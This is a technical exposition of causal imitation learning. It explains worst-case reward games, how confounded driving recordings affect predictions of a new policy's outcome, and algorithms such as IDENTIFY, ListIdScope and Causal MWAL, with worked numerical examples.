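The coin-flip example of Ruan and colleagues, with reward αx + βz − γxz and 0 < α < γ, has the same flaw. Accelerating only when Z = 0 gives a gap of −γ/4, which again tends to zero as the coefficients shrink. They fix the reward first and then note that one policy is best for every reward in the class, so scale does not matter in their derivation. If we set γ = 1, the value is −0.25 and that policy is the only solution.

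### What the value guarantees

Let π̂ be a policy that solves the game, and suppose the true reward r₀ belongs to C. The gap under r₀ is then one of the gaps that the inner step compares, so it cannot be larger than the largest:

E[r₀] − E[r₀ | do(π̂)] ≤ ν

Suppose that some available policy earns as much as the expert under every candidate, so its worst-case gap is zero. Since π̂ has the smallest worst-case gap of all available policies, ν ≤ 0. Together, the two inequalities mean that the agent does at least as well as the expert under the true reward, without knowing which candidate that is.

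The guarantee depends on both assumptions. The first, that the class contains the true reward, is standard in this literature, as *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (2025) notes. We cannot confirm it from the demonstrations, and if it is false, the policy may do worse than the expert.

The second assumption, that a matching policy exists, holds whenever a set of inputs satisfies the sequential π-backdoor criterion. It fails in the tail-light example, where the driver earns 1 and every policy averages 0.5. If we score that outcome by αY with α between 0.5 and 1, every policy has a gap of 0.5α. The gap is largest at α = 1, so the value of the game is 0.5. An engineer can tell from a positive value that the guarantee has failed, provided the agent has predicted the policy's average reward correctly despite the missing light.

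A weaker condition can replace the second one. Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, which introduced this formulation, uses von Neumann's minmax theorem to swap the two steps, so that the reward comes first and the agent responds with the best policy for it. The theorem applies because the agent may choose among policies at random and the candidate rewards include all weighted averages of one another. The value is therefore favourable if, for each candidate reward, some available policy does at least as well as the expert, even if no single policy does so for all of them.

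Syed and Schapire work with Markov decision processes, environments in which the agent sees the current state and the next state depends only on that state and the action. Every reward has an optimal policy in such an environment, so the condition always holds. It is not guaranteed when the imitator sees less than the expert. Syed and Schapire also subtract the expert's reward from the apprentice's, so a good result is positive in their paper and negative here.

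Adding candidates to the class makes it more likely to contain the true reward. It can also raise the value of the game, and never lowers it, because the inner step maximizes over more gaps. The engineer therefore gets a safer assumption but may get a smaller guaranteed improvement.

### Weights on named features

The practice of guessing a reward and then planning with it goes back to *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004). Abbeel and Ng could list a good driver's aims, such as keeping a safe distance, staying away from the kerb and not changing lanes too often, but did not trust themselves to weight them. They therefore assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, w₁f₁ + … + w_k f_k, with weights that are unknown except for a limit on their total size.

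The algorithm keeps a collection of policies, starting with an arbitrary one. In each round, it finds the reward weights under which the expert beats every policy in the collection by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. It stops when no weights let the expert beat every collected policy by more than a small margin. A random mixture of the collected policies then performs nearly as well as the expert.

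A policy's average reward depends only on its average features, so a mixture of policies that reproduces the expert's average features earns about the same reward as the expert under any allowed weights. The proof therefore does not use the weights that the algorithm found, and Abbeel and Ng point out that their method may never recover the true reward.

Because weights could be positive or negative, the class contained the opposite of every candidate reward. This is the same case as the second row of the table, but with more features. However the policy's averages differ from the expert's, some candidate scores the policy below the expert. If the squared weights can sum to at most 1, the worst-case gap equals the straight-line distance between the two sets of averages.

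Such an agent copies bad experts as readily as good ones. In a driving simulator, one of the two researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, including a "nasty" style of hitting as many cars as possible. In that style, the demonstrator was in collision about 12% of the time, and the learned policy about 13%.

Syed and Schapire changed the class rather than the features. They required non-negative weights that sum to 1, with every feature coded so that more of it is better. This rules out a reward for collisions and also fixes the scale. Their simulator had three features: 0 for contact with another car and 1/2 otherwise, 0 for driving on the grass and 1/2 otherwise, and 1/2, 3/4 or 1 for the three speeds. They compared their algorithm with a version of Abbeel and Ng's on two experts:

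| | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad expert | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method | medium | 0 | 0 |
| Fast expert | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method | fast | 0.5 | 0 |

The bad expert drove slowly, aimed at other cars and left the road on purpose. An agent that knows whether each feature raises or lowers the reward can do better on all three, and it needs little from such an expert. The method can also run without an expert. The agent then maximizes its own worst-case reward, and in the simulator it drove at medium speed without collisions.

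When the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, the worst candidate puts all the weight on the feature where the policy does worst relative to the expert. The value is therefore negative only if some policy beats the expert on *every* feature. The fast expert already drove at top speed and never left the road, which no policy can improve on, so the value of that game is zero. A policy that stayed on the road at top speed and had 1.1 collisions per second would have solved the game as well as the one that had 0.5. The algorithm found a better driver than the expert, but it was guaranteed only to find one as good.

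Knowing the sign of every feature may not help either if the features conflict. Suppose the designers in the distance example also care about saving fuel, which the agent does by not accelerating. The reward is wY + (1 − w)(1 − X), with w between 0 and 1. The gap is (2w − 1)(0.9 − p), and since 2w − 1 can be anything from −1 to 1, the agent can again do no better than copy the driver. To do better, it would have to know something about the trade-off. If the designers are sure that distance should get at least three quarters of the weight, 2w − 1 lies between 0.5 and 1, the agent always accelerates, and the value is −0.05 again.

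For a feature whose sign is uncertain, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. They note that doing this for all features forces the value of the game to zero. One such feature is enough, because the worst candidate reward can put all its weight on whichever version favours the expert, so no policy can have a negative worst-case gap. An engineer who wants a guaranteed improvement over the expert therefore has to know the sign of every feature, or know that the uncertain ones carry limited weight.

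### All functions of the recorded variables

An engineer may not want to name features at all. To see what happens then, it helps to rewrite the gap using the *occupancy measure*, which records how often each combination of relevant observations and actions occurs under a policy. With ρ for the expert and ρ_π for the policy, the gap is

Σ r(x, z) ( ρ(x, z) − ρ_π(x, z) )

where the sum runs over all combinations. Suppose that one combination, say accelerating in dense traffic, makes up 5% of the expert's driving and 4% of the policy's. If C contains every function, it contains one that pays a million for that combination and nothing for any other, and the gap under that reward is 10,000. A larger payment would make it larger still. The only way to avoid an unlimited loss is to make every difference zero, which means reproducing the expert's occupancy measure exactly.

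Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proved this for Markov decision processes. They showed that inferring a reward from the set of all functions and then optimizing a policy for it amounts to matching the expert's occupancy measure. The reward acts as a set of Lagrange multipliers, one for each state-action combination, that make the policy match the expert's frequencies. They also add a term that favours random behaviour, to break ties. In the distance example, the inferred reward would be about 2.2Y, because an agent that maximizes 2.2p plus the entropy of its choice (a measure of its randomness) accelerates 90% of the time. The 2.2 reflects how predictable the driver was, and the true α could be anything.

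This class requires the least knowledge, though the engineer still has to assume that the recorded combinations cover everything the reward depends on. It yields a policy that matches the expert whatever the reward is, but gives no way to improve on a poor expert.

Exact matching is also impractical. With limited demonstrations, most combinations in a large environment never appear in the data. An agent that matched the data exactly would have to avoid all of them, including harmless ones that would have appeared in a longer recording.

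Ho and Ermon therefore keep all functions but subtract a penalty ψ(r) that is large for extreme rewards. In the distance example, with the penalty α²/2, the inner step maximizes α(0.9 − p) − α²/2. The best α is 0.9 − p, and the maximum is (0.9 − p)²/2, a smooth measure of how far the policy is from the driver. In general, each penalty turns the inner step into some measure of distance between two occupancy measures, and the agent minimizes that distance. Ruan and colleagues extend the result to causal diagrams with hidden confounders.

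In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the algorithm that Ho and Ermon built on this idea, the penalty leads to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only if the two distributions coincide. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates the equivalence for an unrestricted class of rewards. By choosing a penalty, the engineer therefore specifies which departures from the expert are serious, but not whether a departure is better or worse than what the expert did.

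Bounding the reward has a similar effect to adding a penalty. If C contains every function with values between 0 and 1, the worst candidate assigns 1 wherever the expert's frequency exceeds the policy's and 0 elsewhere. The worst-case gap is the sum of those excesses, which in the distance example is the difference between p and 0.9. Even if the agent cannot match the expert exactly, a sum of 0.03 means that it falls at most 0.03 short of the expert under any reward in C.

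### Rewards that rise with a variable

The class of *monotone* rewards, which never fall when a chosen variable rises, lies between weighted sums of named features and the class of all functions. An extra ten metres behind a truck may matter a great deal at close range and hardly at all at 100 metres. A weighted sum with distance as a feature would value the extra ten metres equally in both cases. A monotone class allows the value to differ because it restricts only the direction of the curve, not its shape.

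For a single variable and rewards between 0 and 1, the worst monotone candidate is always a step function, which equals 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. Every other monotone reward on that scale is a weighted average of steps and constants, so it cannot produce a larger gap than the worst of them. A policy therefore does at least as well as the expert under every reward in the class if the variable exceeds each threshold at least as often under the policy as under the expert. A policy that keeps a distance of 20 metres or more for a larger share of the time than the expert still fails this condition if it also spends more time within 5 metres.

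In the example, the distance Y takes only two values, so there is one threshold, and every policy with p of at least 0.9 is safe. But the value of the game is zero, because the class includes constant rewards, which never fall, and all policies are equal under a constant reward. Knowing the direction lets the agent move away from the expert in that direction. To guarantee a gain, the engineer would also have to assume that the reward rises by at least some amount, which is what the lower limit of 0.5 on α ensures.

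In their test on the highD footage, Ruan and colleagues used the knowledge that the expected reward was a monotone function of its inputs. Instead of restricting the class of candidate rewards, they used *reward augmentation*, a technique described in *InfoGAIL* (2017) that adds a bonus for favoured behaviour to the usual matching objective. The motive is the same as for Syed and Schapire's weights, since it is often easy to state a preference about behaviour even when one cannot specify the full reward.

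A bonus works differently from a restricted class. If we add a bonus of λp for accelerating to the earlier quadratic penalty, the agent minimizes (0.9 − p)²/2 − λp, which gives p = 0.9 + λ as long as λ is at most 0.1. With λ = 0.05, it accelerates 95% of the time, gaining 0.05α if α is positive and losing 0.05|α| if α is negative. The engineer picks λ, which determines how far the policy moves, so the solution no longer has the worst-case guarantee by itself. The engineer has to check separately that the new policy is safe for every monotone reward. That check is easy with one two-valued variable, but with several variables, improving one can worsen another.

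### The size of the class and the number of demonstrations

So far the expert's frequencies have been exact, but in practice the agent estimates them from a limited number of demonstrations. With a larger class, estimation errors are more likely to affect the agent's policy. In the distance example, suppose a short recording shows the driver accelerating 87% of the time. If α can be anywhere between −1 and 1, the agent also accelerates 87% of the time, whereas if α is between 0.5 and 1, it still always accelerates and the error affects only its estimate of how much it has gained.

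For weighted features, the number of demonstrations needed grows slowly as the class gets larger. In Syed and Schapire's formula, it grows with the logarithm of the number of features. If the engineer tolerates an error of 30% of the largest possible total reward, wants 95% confidence, and has no other sources of error, the formula gives 958 demonstrations for 3 features and 1,879 for 300.

More recent work replaces features with a finite list of N candidate rewards of any form, each with values between 0 and 1. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks with a single decision, such as answering a question, in which the agent sees everything that affects the reward. The paper contrasts two assumptions. Engineers who train a model to copy answers usually assume that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a manageable set, while those who infer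 a reward assume that the standard for a correct answer belongs to one.

A mathematics problem can have millions of correct solutions that differ only in wording, so describing what makes a solution correct is easier than predicting which one a given student will write. Joshi and colleagues prove that when the demonstrator is optimal, the assumption about rewards is strictly weaker than the assumption about policies. They also construct simple cases in which the usual method, copying by maximum likelihood, fails to learn while theirs succeeds.

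The number of demonstrations they need grows with log N, so going from a thousand candidates to a million only doubles that term. For a neural network, Joshi and colleagues suggest counting up to 32 units of log N per parameter, since a computer typically stores a parameter in 32 bits. A reward network with a million parameters would then have a log N of up to 32 million, compared with about 20 for a list of a million candidates.

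The number of demonstrations needed also depends on the expert's quality. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) proves that an agent which gives one answer may need a number of demonstrations proportional to log N/ε² to come within ε of an arbitrary demonstrator, while log N/ε is enough if the demonstrator is optimal. The paper's example is a question with one right and one wrong answer, and a demonstrator who gives the right one only slightly more than half of the time. The agent has to work out which answer the demonstrator gives more often, and detecting a bias of size ε takes on the order of 1/ε² observations. An agent that can submit two answers can give both, but a driving agent can't accelerate and hold back at the same time.

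Chakraborty and Ma also consider the worst-case game's requirement that one policy compete with the demonstrator under every candidate reward at once. An agent that gives one answer needs no more demonstrations for this, up to a constant factor, than for competing under a single unknown reward. The need for data is therefore seldom the main reason to keep a list of candidates short. Adding a thousand candidates requires few additional demonstrations, but if one of them is the negative of a reward already on the list, the agent is no longer guaranteed to beat the demonstrator. These results assume that the demonstrator acted on the same information as the agent, so they do not cover a driver who reacts to a tail light the agent cannot see.

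## Predicting what a new policy would do from confounded recordings

To score a policy in the worst-case game, the agent needs the policy's occupancy measure, which is how often each combination of observations and actions occurs. For the expert, it can count these combinations in the recordings. For a new policy, it has to predict their frequencies, and a hidden cause can make the usual prediction wrong without leaving any sign in the data.

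### How ordinary IRL approves every policy

In the example of the distance between two cars, the front car brakes half of the time, and U = 1 when it does. The driver behind sees the tail light and accelerates (X = 1) exactly when the front car is not braking, so X = ¬U. The recorded outcome is Y = X ⊕ U, where Y = 1 means a good distance, and the true reward is αY with α > 0. This driver therefore always gets Y = 1 and a reward of α.

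Ordinary IRL takes the average recorded outcome for each action and weights it by how often the policy would choose that action:

E[Y | X = 0] π(0) + E[Y | X = 1] π(1)

Both averages are 1, so the predicted outcome is 1 whatever the policy does. Every policy then has a gap of zero under every α, and the algorithm may return any of them. Suppose it returns the policy that always accelerates. On the road, this policy keeps a good distance only when the front car is not braking, so it gets a reward of 0.5α, as does every other policy that cannot observe the tail light.

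With α between 0.5 and 1, the value of the game should be 0.5, which would have been a warning to the engineer, but the ordinary calculation gives 0. The mistake is to treat E[Y | X = 1] as the average outcome of making the car accelerate at any moment. It is the average only over moments when the driver chose to accelerate, and the driver did so only when it was safe.

Recording another variable may not help. Ruan and colleagues give a version in which the footage also shows the surrounding traffic Z, which depends on a car horn U₁ and the wind U₂, both unrecorded. With Z = U₁ ⊕ U₂, action X = U₁ and reward Y = ¬X ⊕ Z ⊕ U₂, the expert always earns 1, so the average reward is 1 for every recorded combination of traffic and action. But if a policy sets the action, the average is 0.5 for each combination.

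### When the ordinary prediction is correct

Ordinary prediction works if the recordings include everything that influences the expert's actions. We can then take the probability of a recorded run, replace the expert's rules with the new policy's, and keep every other factor. Statisticians call the result the G-formula, which James Robins introduced in 1986 for medical treatments given in sequence.

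When there are hidden causes, we may still be able to predict a policy's effect from the effects of fixed actions. Tian (2012), in *Identifying Dynamic Sequential Plans*, starts from the equation

P(y | do(π)) = Σ π(x | z) P(y, z | do(x))

where the sum runs over x and z. If the policy ignores z, this reduces to the effect of each action on the outcome, P(y | do(x)). If the policy reacts to z, we need the joint distribution of the outcome and the observation, which is harder to obtain. Tian gives an example with two treatments in which the recordings determine the effect of a plan fixed in advance, but not of a plan whose second treatment depends on a measurement taken after the first.

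Even an accurate and timely observation can therefore make a policy's effect impossible to predict. Tian shows that the only observations that matter here are those that still influence the outcome under the policy. If the recordings determine the joint distribution of these observations and the outcome under fixed actions, they also determine the policy's effect. Correa and Bareinboim proved the converse in 2019.

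### Inputs that are safe for cloning but not for prediction

An engineer can use the sequential π-backdoor criterion to determine which inputs are safe for cloning, but those inputs may not allow the agent to predict what other policies would do. Ruan and colleagues show this with a diagram in which the imitator sees Z₁, chooses X₁, sees Z₂ and chooses X₂. Both actions and Z₂ affect the reward Y directly, and Z₂ also affects the expert's X₂. Three hidden causes each affect one pair of neighbouring variables in the chain X₂ ↔ Z₂ ↔ Z₁ ↔ Y.

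In one policy scope, X₁ depends on Z₁ and X₂ depends on Z₂. Nothing in the diagram influences the expert's X₁, so X₁ has no backdoor path. For X₂, observing Z₂ blocks the path X₂ ← Z₂ → Y. The hidden chain also stays blocked, because Z₁ is a collider on it and is not an input to X₂. The scope therefore satisfies the criterion, and a clone with these inputs matches the expert.

Two small models that fit the diagram show why prediction fails. In both, X₁ is a fair coin flip, and A, B and C are hidden fair coin flips.

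| Variable | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Z₁ | A ⊕ B | A |
| Z₂ | B ⊕ C | B |
| X₂ (expert) | C | C |
| Y | A ⊕ X₁ | A ⊕ X₁ ⊕ Z₂ ⊕ X₂ |

In both models, the four recorded variables look like independent coin flips, and the reward always equals Z₁ ⊕ X₁ ⊕ Z₂ ⊕ X₂. Nobody could tell the models apart from the recordings, even if the recordings included the reward. But they disagree about new policies:

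| Policy | Average reward, model 1 | Average reward, model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| clone of the expert | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X₁ = Z₁ and X₂ = ¬Z₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| X₁ = Z₁ and X₂ = Z₂ | 0.5 | 0 |
| X₁ ignores Z₁, X₂ depends only on Z₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The clone is safe because it flips a coin at both steps, as the expert in effect did. Behavioral cloning needs to be right only about this policy, whereas the game compares all policies in the scope. The last row suggests that withholding Z₁ from the first action would fix the problem.

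### Minimal scopes

A scope that satisfies the sequential π-backdoor criterion is *minimal* if removing one or more of its inputs always makes it fail the criterion. The scope above is not minimal, because X₁ needs no input. If X₁ has no inputs and X₂ depends on Z₂, the scope is minimal, because removing Z₂ would leave the path X₂ ← Z₂ → Y open. An engineer can look for a minimal scope by starting with any scope that satisfies the criterion and deleting inputs as long as it still does.

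Ruan and colleagues prove that, for every policy with a minimal scope,

E[Y | do(π)] = Σ r(x, z) ρ_π(x, z)

where r(x, z) is the average reward for a recorded combination of actions and observations, E[Y | x, z], and ρ_π is the policy's occupancy measure. For the two-action diagram,

ρ_π(x₁, z₂, x₂) = π₁(x₁) P(z₂ | x₁) π₂(x₂ | z₂)

The engineer chooses π₁ and π₂. The middle factor comes from the demonstrations and gives the probability of each second observation after each first action. In longer tasks, each additional action adds the probability of its inputs given all earlier actions and inputs in the formula, and the policy's rule for choosing the action. The formula omits actions that cannot affect the reward when the policy is followed. In the earlier example where a second action repairs the first, only P(z) π₂(x₂ | z) remains.

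For example, take a task that satisfies the theorem's conditions and in which the first action can change the second observation. Suppose the gap ahead is short in 70% of recorded cases after the driver accelerated, and in 20% after the driver held back. A policy that first holds back, and then accelerates exactly when the gap is long, would accelerate at the second step 80% of the time. We can predict this without knowing the reward. The agent then uses the same occupancy measure to score the policy under each candidate reward r.

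The proof replaces the expert's rules with the policy's one at a time, starting with the last action. At each replacement, we multiply the probability of every recorded history by π(x | z), the probability that the policy would choose the recorded action, and divide by the probability that the expert chose it given all the actions and inputs that come earlier in the formula. This is valid if no backdoor path between the action and the reward is open given those same actions and inputs. The criterion guarantees only that the paths are blocked given the action's own inputs. Conditioning on earlier inputs as well can open a path if one of them is a collider. In the two-action diagram, Z₁ is such a collider, and conditioning on it opens the hidden chain from X₂ to Y.

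In a minimal scope, no earlier input can open a path. Every input is upstream of the action that uses it or of the reward, because otherwise we could delete it. If an earlier input opened a path, we could follow the arrows out of that input to construct a backdoor path that the action's own inputs do not block, and the scope would not satisfy the criterion.

The argument also requires the demonstrations to include any action the new policy might take in a given situation, because it divides by the probability of that action. If no driver ever accelerated in some situation, that probability is zero, and the footage doesn't show what happens next. The theorem assumes exact probabilities, but with real footage they must be estimated. Actions the expert rarely took get large weights, so predictions about policies that favour them are unreliable.

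Narrowing the scope can also exclude a better policy. In model 2, the policy X₁ = Z₁ and X₂ = ¬Z₂ earns 1, while every policy in the minimal scope earns 0.5. In model 1, the same policy gains nothing. Since the agent cannot tell from the recordings which model is true, it has to give up the possible gain if it wants a reliable prediction.

### Prediction when cloning has no guarantee

The agent can sometimes play the game even if no scope satisfies the backdoor criterion. Call a scope *identifiable* if the diagram and the recordings would determine the average reward of every policy in it if the reward were also recorded. Ruan and colleagues prove that a scope is identifiable exactly when one can write each policy's average reward in the form above, Σ r(x, z) ρ_π(x, z), with ρ_π computed from the policy and the actual recordings. The missing reward enters only through r, so the agent can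 substitute its candidate rewards for r and play the same game.

The front-door diagram, where X affects Y only through a recorded variable (here Z) and a hidden cause U links X to Y, is an example. Cloning has no guarantee there, but for a policy without inputs the front-door formula gives

ρ_π(x, z) = P(x) Σ P(z | x′) π(x′)

where the sum runs over x′, the action that the policy takes. The x outside the sum is the expert's action, which carries information about the hidden cause and therefore keeps its recorded frequency. ρ_π is no longer literally how often the policy produces x and z together. Even for a policy that always chooses 0, it gives weight to x = 1.

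Ruan and colleagues use a model in which U is 1 with probability 0.75, the expert's action X is a fair coin flip independent of U, and Z is X ⊕ U_Z, where U_Z is 1 with probability 0.75. The reward is Y = 0.5U + 0.5Z. In the recordings, Z is 1 in 75% of cases with X = 0 and 25% of cases with X = 1, or 50% overall. The average reward is 0.375 when Z = 0 and 0.875 when Z = 1, whichever action the expert took. The expert's average reward is therefore 0.625. Always choosing X = 0 would give an average of 0.25 × 0.375 + 0.75 × 0.875 = 0.75, and always choosing X = 1 would give 0.5.

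The diagram allows a hidden cause to affect X, but in this model none does, so ordinary prediction gives the same three numbers. Another of their models tests the formula properly. U is again 1 with probability 0.75, X is U ⊕ U_X with U_X equal to 1 with probability 0.7, Z is X ⊕ U_Z with U_Z equal to 1 with probability 0.25, and the reward is U ⊕ Z. Working through the formula gives:

| x | z | r(x, z) | Expert's occupancy | Always 0 | Always 1 |
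|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8750 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1250 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5625 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4375 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| **Average reward** | | | **0.600** | **0.625** | **0.375** |

These averages match what we get by setting X directly in the model. Ordinary prediction would put the two fixed policies at about 0.69 and 0.47, both too high. It would also predict that a clone earns 0.6, the same as the expert, but the clone earns 0.525.

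Even with correct predictions, every policy in the first model has a worst-case gap of 0.25 if the candidates include every function of x and z with values from 0 to 1. One candidate rewards the agent for keeping the recorded link between X and Z. No policy can reproduce that link, because the x in the formula is the expert's action, not the agent's. If the engineer knows that r never falls when z rises, the smallest worst-case gap drops to 0, and the policy that achieves this always chooses 0. If r also rises by at least 0.25 between z = 0 and z = 1, the smallest worst-case gap is −0.0625. The true improvement over the expert is 0.125, because the true r rises by 0.5.

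Stating such knowledge takes care, because r(x, z) depends on both what the designers value and what the expert's action reveals about U. If the reward rises with z for every value of U, then r also rises with z in the front-door diagram. But an engineer who believes that the action has no direct effect on the reward cannot conclude that r is independent of x. In the table, r depends strongly on x even though the reward U ⊕ Z doesn't take X as an input.

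### How the IDENTIFY procedure works

For larger diagrams, an algorithm called IDENTIFY can decide whether a prediction formula exists and construct it. It relies on *confounded components*, which are groups of variables that two-headed arrows connect, directly or in a chain. Zhang and colleagues first simplify the diagram by removing any unrecorded variable that has its own node, such as the tail light, and drawing the arrows that its influence implies. The reward stays in the diagram as if the recordings included it. IDENTIFY then takes these steps:

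1. Redraw the diagram with the policy in charge, and keep only the reward and the variables upstream of it.
2. Set the actions aside and divide the other variables into confounded components, the targets. The effects of fixed actions are a product of one factor per target: the distribution of its variables when an intervention fixes everything else.
3. Divide the original diagram, including the actions, into components in the same way. The recordings determine the factor of each of these larger components.
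4. Shrink each larger component down to the target inside it. To do so, sum over any variables that are not upstream of the target within the component, split what is left into components again, and repeat with the one that contains the target.
5. Stop when only the target is left, which gives its factor, or when other variables remain but all of them are upstream of the target, which means failure.

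In the front-door diagram, the targets are {Z} and {Y}, and the larger components are {Z} and {X, Y}. The factor for Z is P(z | x), and the factor for {X, Y} is P(x) P(y | x, z). X influences Y only through Z, which is outside the {X, Y} component, so X is not upstream of Y within it. The procedure therefore sums over x to get Σ P(x) P(y | x, z). Multiplying this by the factor for Z and by the policy gives the front-door formula.

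In the tail-light diagram, acceleration affects the reward directly. X is therefore upstream of Y inside their shared component, so the procedure cannot sum over X and fails. Ruan and colleagues mistakenly swap the two stopping conditions in their listing, so a program that followed it literally would reject the front-door diagram.

Huang and Valtorta (2006) and Shpitser and Pearl (2006) proved that the underlying method is complete, meaning that when it fails, no formula exists for that diagram, and more recordings of the same variables will not produce one. When it succeeds, the reward appears in only one factor, because nothing upstream of the reward depends on it. The unknown part of the answer therefore always takes the form r(x, z).

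The front-door formula sums over every value of Z, which is infeasible if Z is an image. Zhang and colleagues instead train a simulated environment, with one neural network for each variable, until it fits the diagram and produces the same recordings, and then run the policy in it. An identifiable quantity has the same value in every model that fits, so the simulation doesn't have to reproduce the real mechanisms. In a test on 100 random front-door models with two-valued variables, the predicted effects of fixed actions were off by about 0.002 on average.

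The simulation produces a number even when the quantity is not identifiable. More than one model then fits the recordings, and the number depends on which one training reaches. In the two-action example, training could reach model 1 and predict a reward of 0.5, or reach model 2 and predict a reward of 1 for the same policy. The engineer therefore has to run IDENTIFY first to check that the quantity is identifiable.

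### Searching for usable inputs

If IDENTIFY fails for the widest scope, it may still succeed for a narrower one. Any subset of an identifiable scope is also identifiable, because a policy with fewer inputs is a special case of one with more. Ruan and colleagues use this fact in a search algorithm called ListIdScope, which tracks two sets of observations, those the scope must include and those it may include. The first set starts empty, and the second starts with everything the imitator can see.

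The algorithm first tests whether the scope that uses all allowed observations is identifiable. If it is, the algorithm outputs that scope and leaves this branch of the search, since every narrower scope is a restriction of it. Otherwise, the algorithm tests the scope that uses only the included observations. If that scope is not identifiable either, adding observations cannot make it identifiable, so the algorithm abandons the branch. If it is identifiable, the algorithm picks an undecided observation and searches twice, once with that observation included and once with it forbidden.

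In the two-action diagram, the second action may use Z₁, X₁ and Z₂. The widest scope fails and the scope with no inputs passes. Suppose the algorithm then picks Z₁. With Z₁ included, even the narrowest scope fails, so one test eliminates all four combinations that contain it. With Z₁ excluded, the widest remaining scope passes. In that scope, X₁ has no inputs and X₂ depends on X₁ and Z₂, so the second action has more information than it did under the minimal scope.

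The algorithm gives each included observation to every action for which it is available in time, so it doesn't have to choose inputs separately for each action. This reduces the number of possible scopes in the example from 16 to 8. Ruan and colleagues prove that for every policy with an identifiable scope, the algorithm lists a scope with an equally good policy. This is because if one action that matters already uses an observation, that observation is already upstream of the reward, and giving it to another action doesn't make prediction harder. An earlier algorithm by Zhang and colleagues, for single actions, lists every identifiable scope, including the redundant narrower ones.

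ListIdScope has *polynomial delay*, which means the time before the first result and between consecutive results grows at most polynomially with the size of the diagram. This is because the algorithm continues down a branch only if the narrowest scope there is identifiable, so every branch it continues down leads to at least one result. An engineer can use each scope as soon as it appears.

The total running time can still be exponential because the list can be exponentially long. Suppose that X affects Y directly, that 30 observations form 15 pairs, and that each pair A, B lies on its own chain of hidden confounding, X ↔ A ↔ B ↔ Y. A policy can use either member of each pair, but its effect is not identifiable if it uses both members of any pair. The list then contains 2¹⁵ = 32,768 scopes. Producing it at one second per scope would take about nine hours, or 34 years with 60 observations.

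The order of the list is also unrelated to how good the policies are. To find the best guarantee, the agent must solve the game for every scope on the list and keep the policy with the lowest value. If the engineer stops early, the policies found so far are still predictable, but a later scope might have allowed a much better policy.

### Longer episodes

The occupancy formula becomes harder to use as a task gets longer, because the probability of each observation may depend on everything before it. With two possible actions and two possible observations per step, there are more than a million possible histories after ten steps, and most of them would never occur in a realistic set of recordings.

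For a driving model with no fixed end, Ruan and colleagues assume that the next observation depends only on the current observation and action, and that this relation stays the same over time. The agent can then estimate one table of transition probabilities from all the footage and use it at every step. Each action depends on the current observation and the previous observation and action. The first assumption would fail if a hidden influence such as bad weather lasted for the whole trip, because older observations would then contain information about the weather that the last step alone does not.

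Tagor and colleagues avoid much of the prediction problem by letting the agent practise. Their newer algorithms use the diagram to choose the agent's inputs, but learn what happens after each action from the agent's own attempts. This is easy for a simulated ant in a maze, but on a highway it brings back the danger that made engineers turn to demonstrations. A simulator built from the drone footage would be safer, but its traffic would have to come from the same confounded recordings. Its designers would again have to predict what happens when a different driver takes over.

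## Algorithms that solve the game and their experimental results

An agent that can predict a policy's occupancy measure can score that policy under every candidate reward. But it still has to find the policy with the smallest worst-case gap, and there are usually far too many policies to score one by one. Ruan and colleagues adapted two existing algorithms to this search. Causal MWAL handles rewards that are weighted sums of named features, and Causal GAIL handles rewards of any form.

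### A game that needs a mixture of policies

Take two features, say distance to other cars and progress along the road, each coded so that more is better. The agent doesn't know how the designers weight them, only that the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. It can follow policy A or policy B:

| | Average distance | Average progress | Gap on distance | Gap on progress | Worst-case gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
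| Expert | 0.6 | 0.5 | | | |
| Policy A | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Policy B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Even mixture | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Policy A loses to the expert by 0.1 if all the weight is on progress, and policy B loses by 0.1 if all the weight is on distance. If the agent instead flips a fair coin before each run and follows A or B for the whole run, it beats the expert by 0.1 on average on both features, and therefore under every weighting. Any other mixture of the two policies does worse on one of the features, so the value of the game is −0.1.

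This gain is an average over coin flips. If the designers care only about progress, the agent falls 0.1 short of the expert, on average, in the runs where the coin picks A. An engineer who cannot accept this shortfall needs a single policy that beats the expert on both features, which neither A nor B does.

### Causal MWAL

Causal MWAL is based on Syed and Schapire's multiplicative-weights algorithm and keeps their assumption that no feature has a negative weight. It builds the mixture one policy at a time:

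1. Estimate the expert's average features from the demonstrations, and derive the formula for a policy's occupancy measure from the causal diagram.
2. Give every feature the same weight.
3. Find the policy that earns the most under the current weights.
4. Compute that policy's average features. Shift weight towards the features on which the expert leads, and away from those on which the policy leads.
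5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for J rounds, then return a mixture that picks each of the J policies with probability 1/J.

In the example, A and B tie under equal weights. If the agent picks A in the first round, the weight on distance falls from 0.5 to about 0.497 (with J = 100), which makes B the better policy in the second round. Picking B then returns the weights to their starting values. Each pair of rounds therefore uses both policies, and the algorithm ends with the even mixture.

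The listing printed by Ruan and colleagues reverses the sign of the weight update. A program that followed it literally would put more weight on distance after choosing A, choose A again in every later round, and return a policy that can perform 0.1 worse than the expert.

The error of a multiplicative-weights method shrinks roughly with √(log k / J), where k is the number of features. Halving the error takes four times as many rounds, but adding features requires few extra rounds. Step 3 takes the most computation, because every round requires solving a complete planning problem. When the variables take only a few values, the agent can solve the problem exactly by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last decision. Otherwise it has to approximate.

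### Causal GAIL

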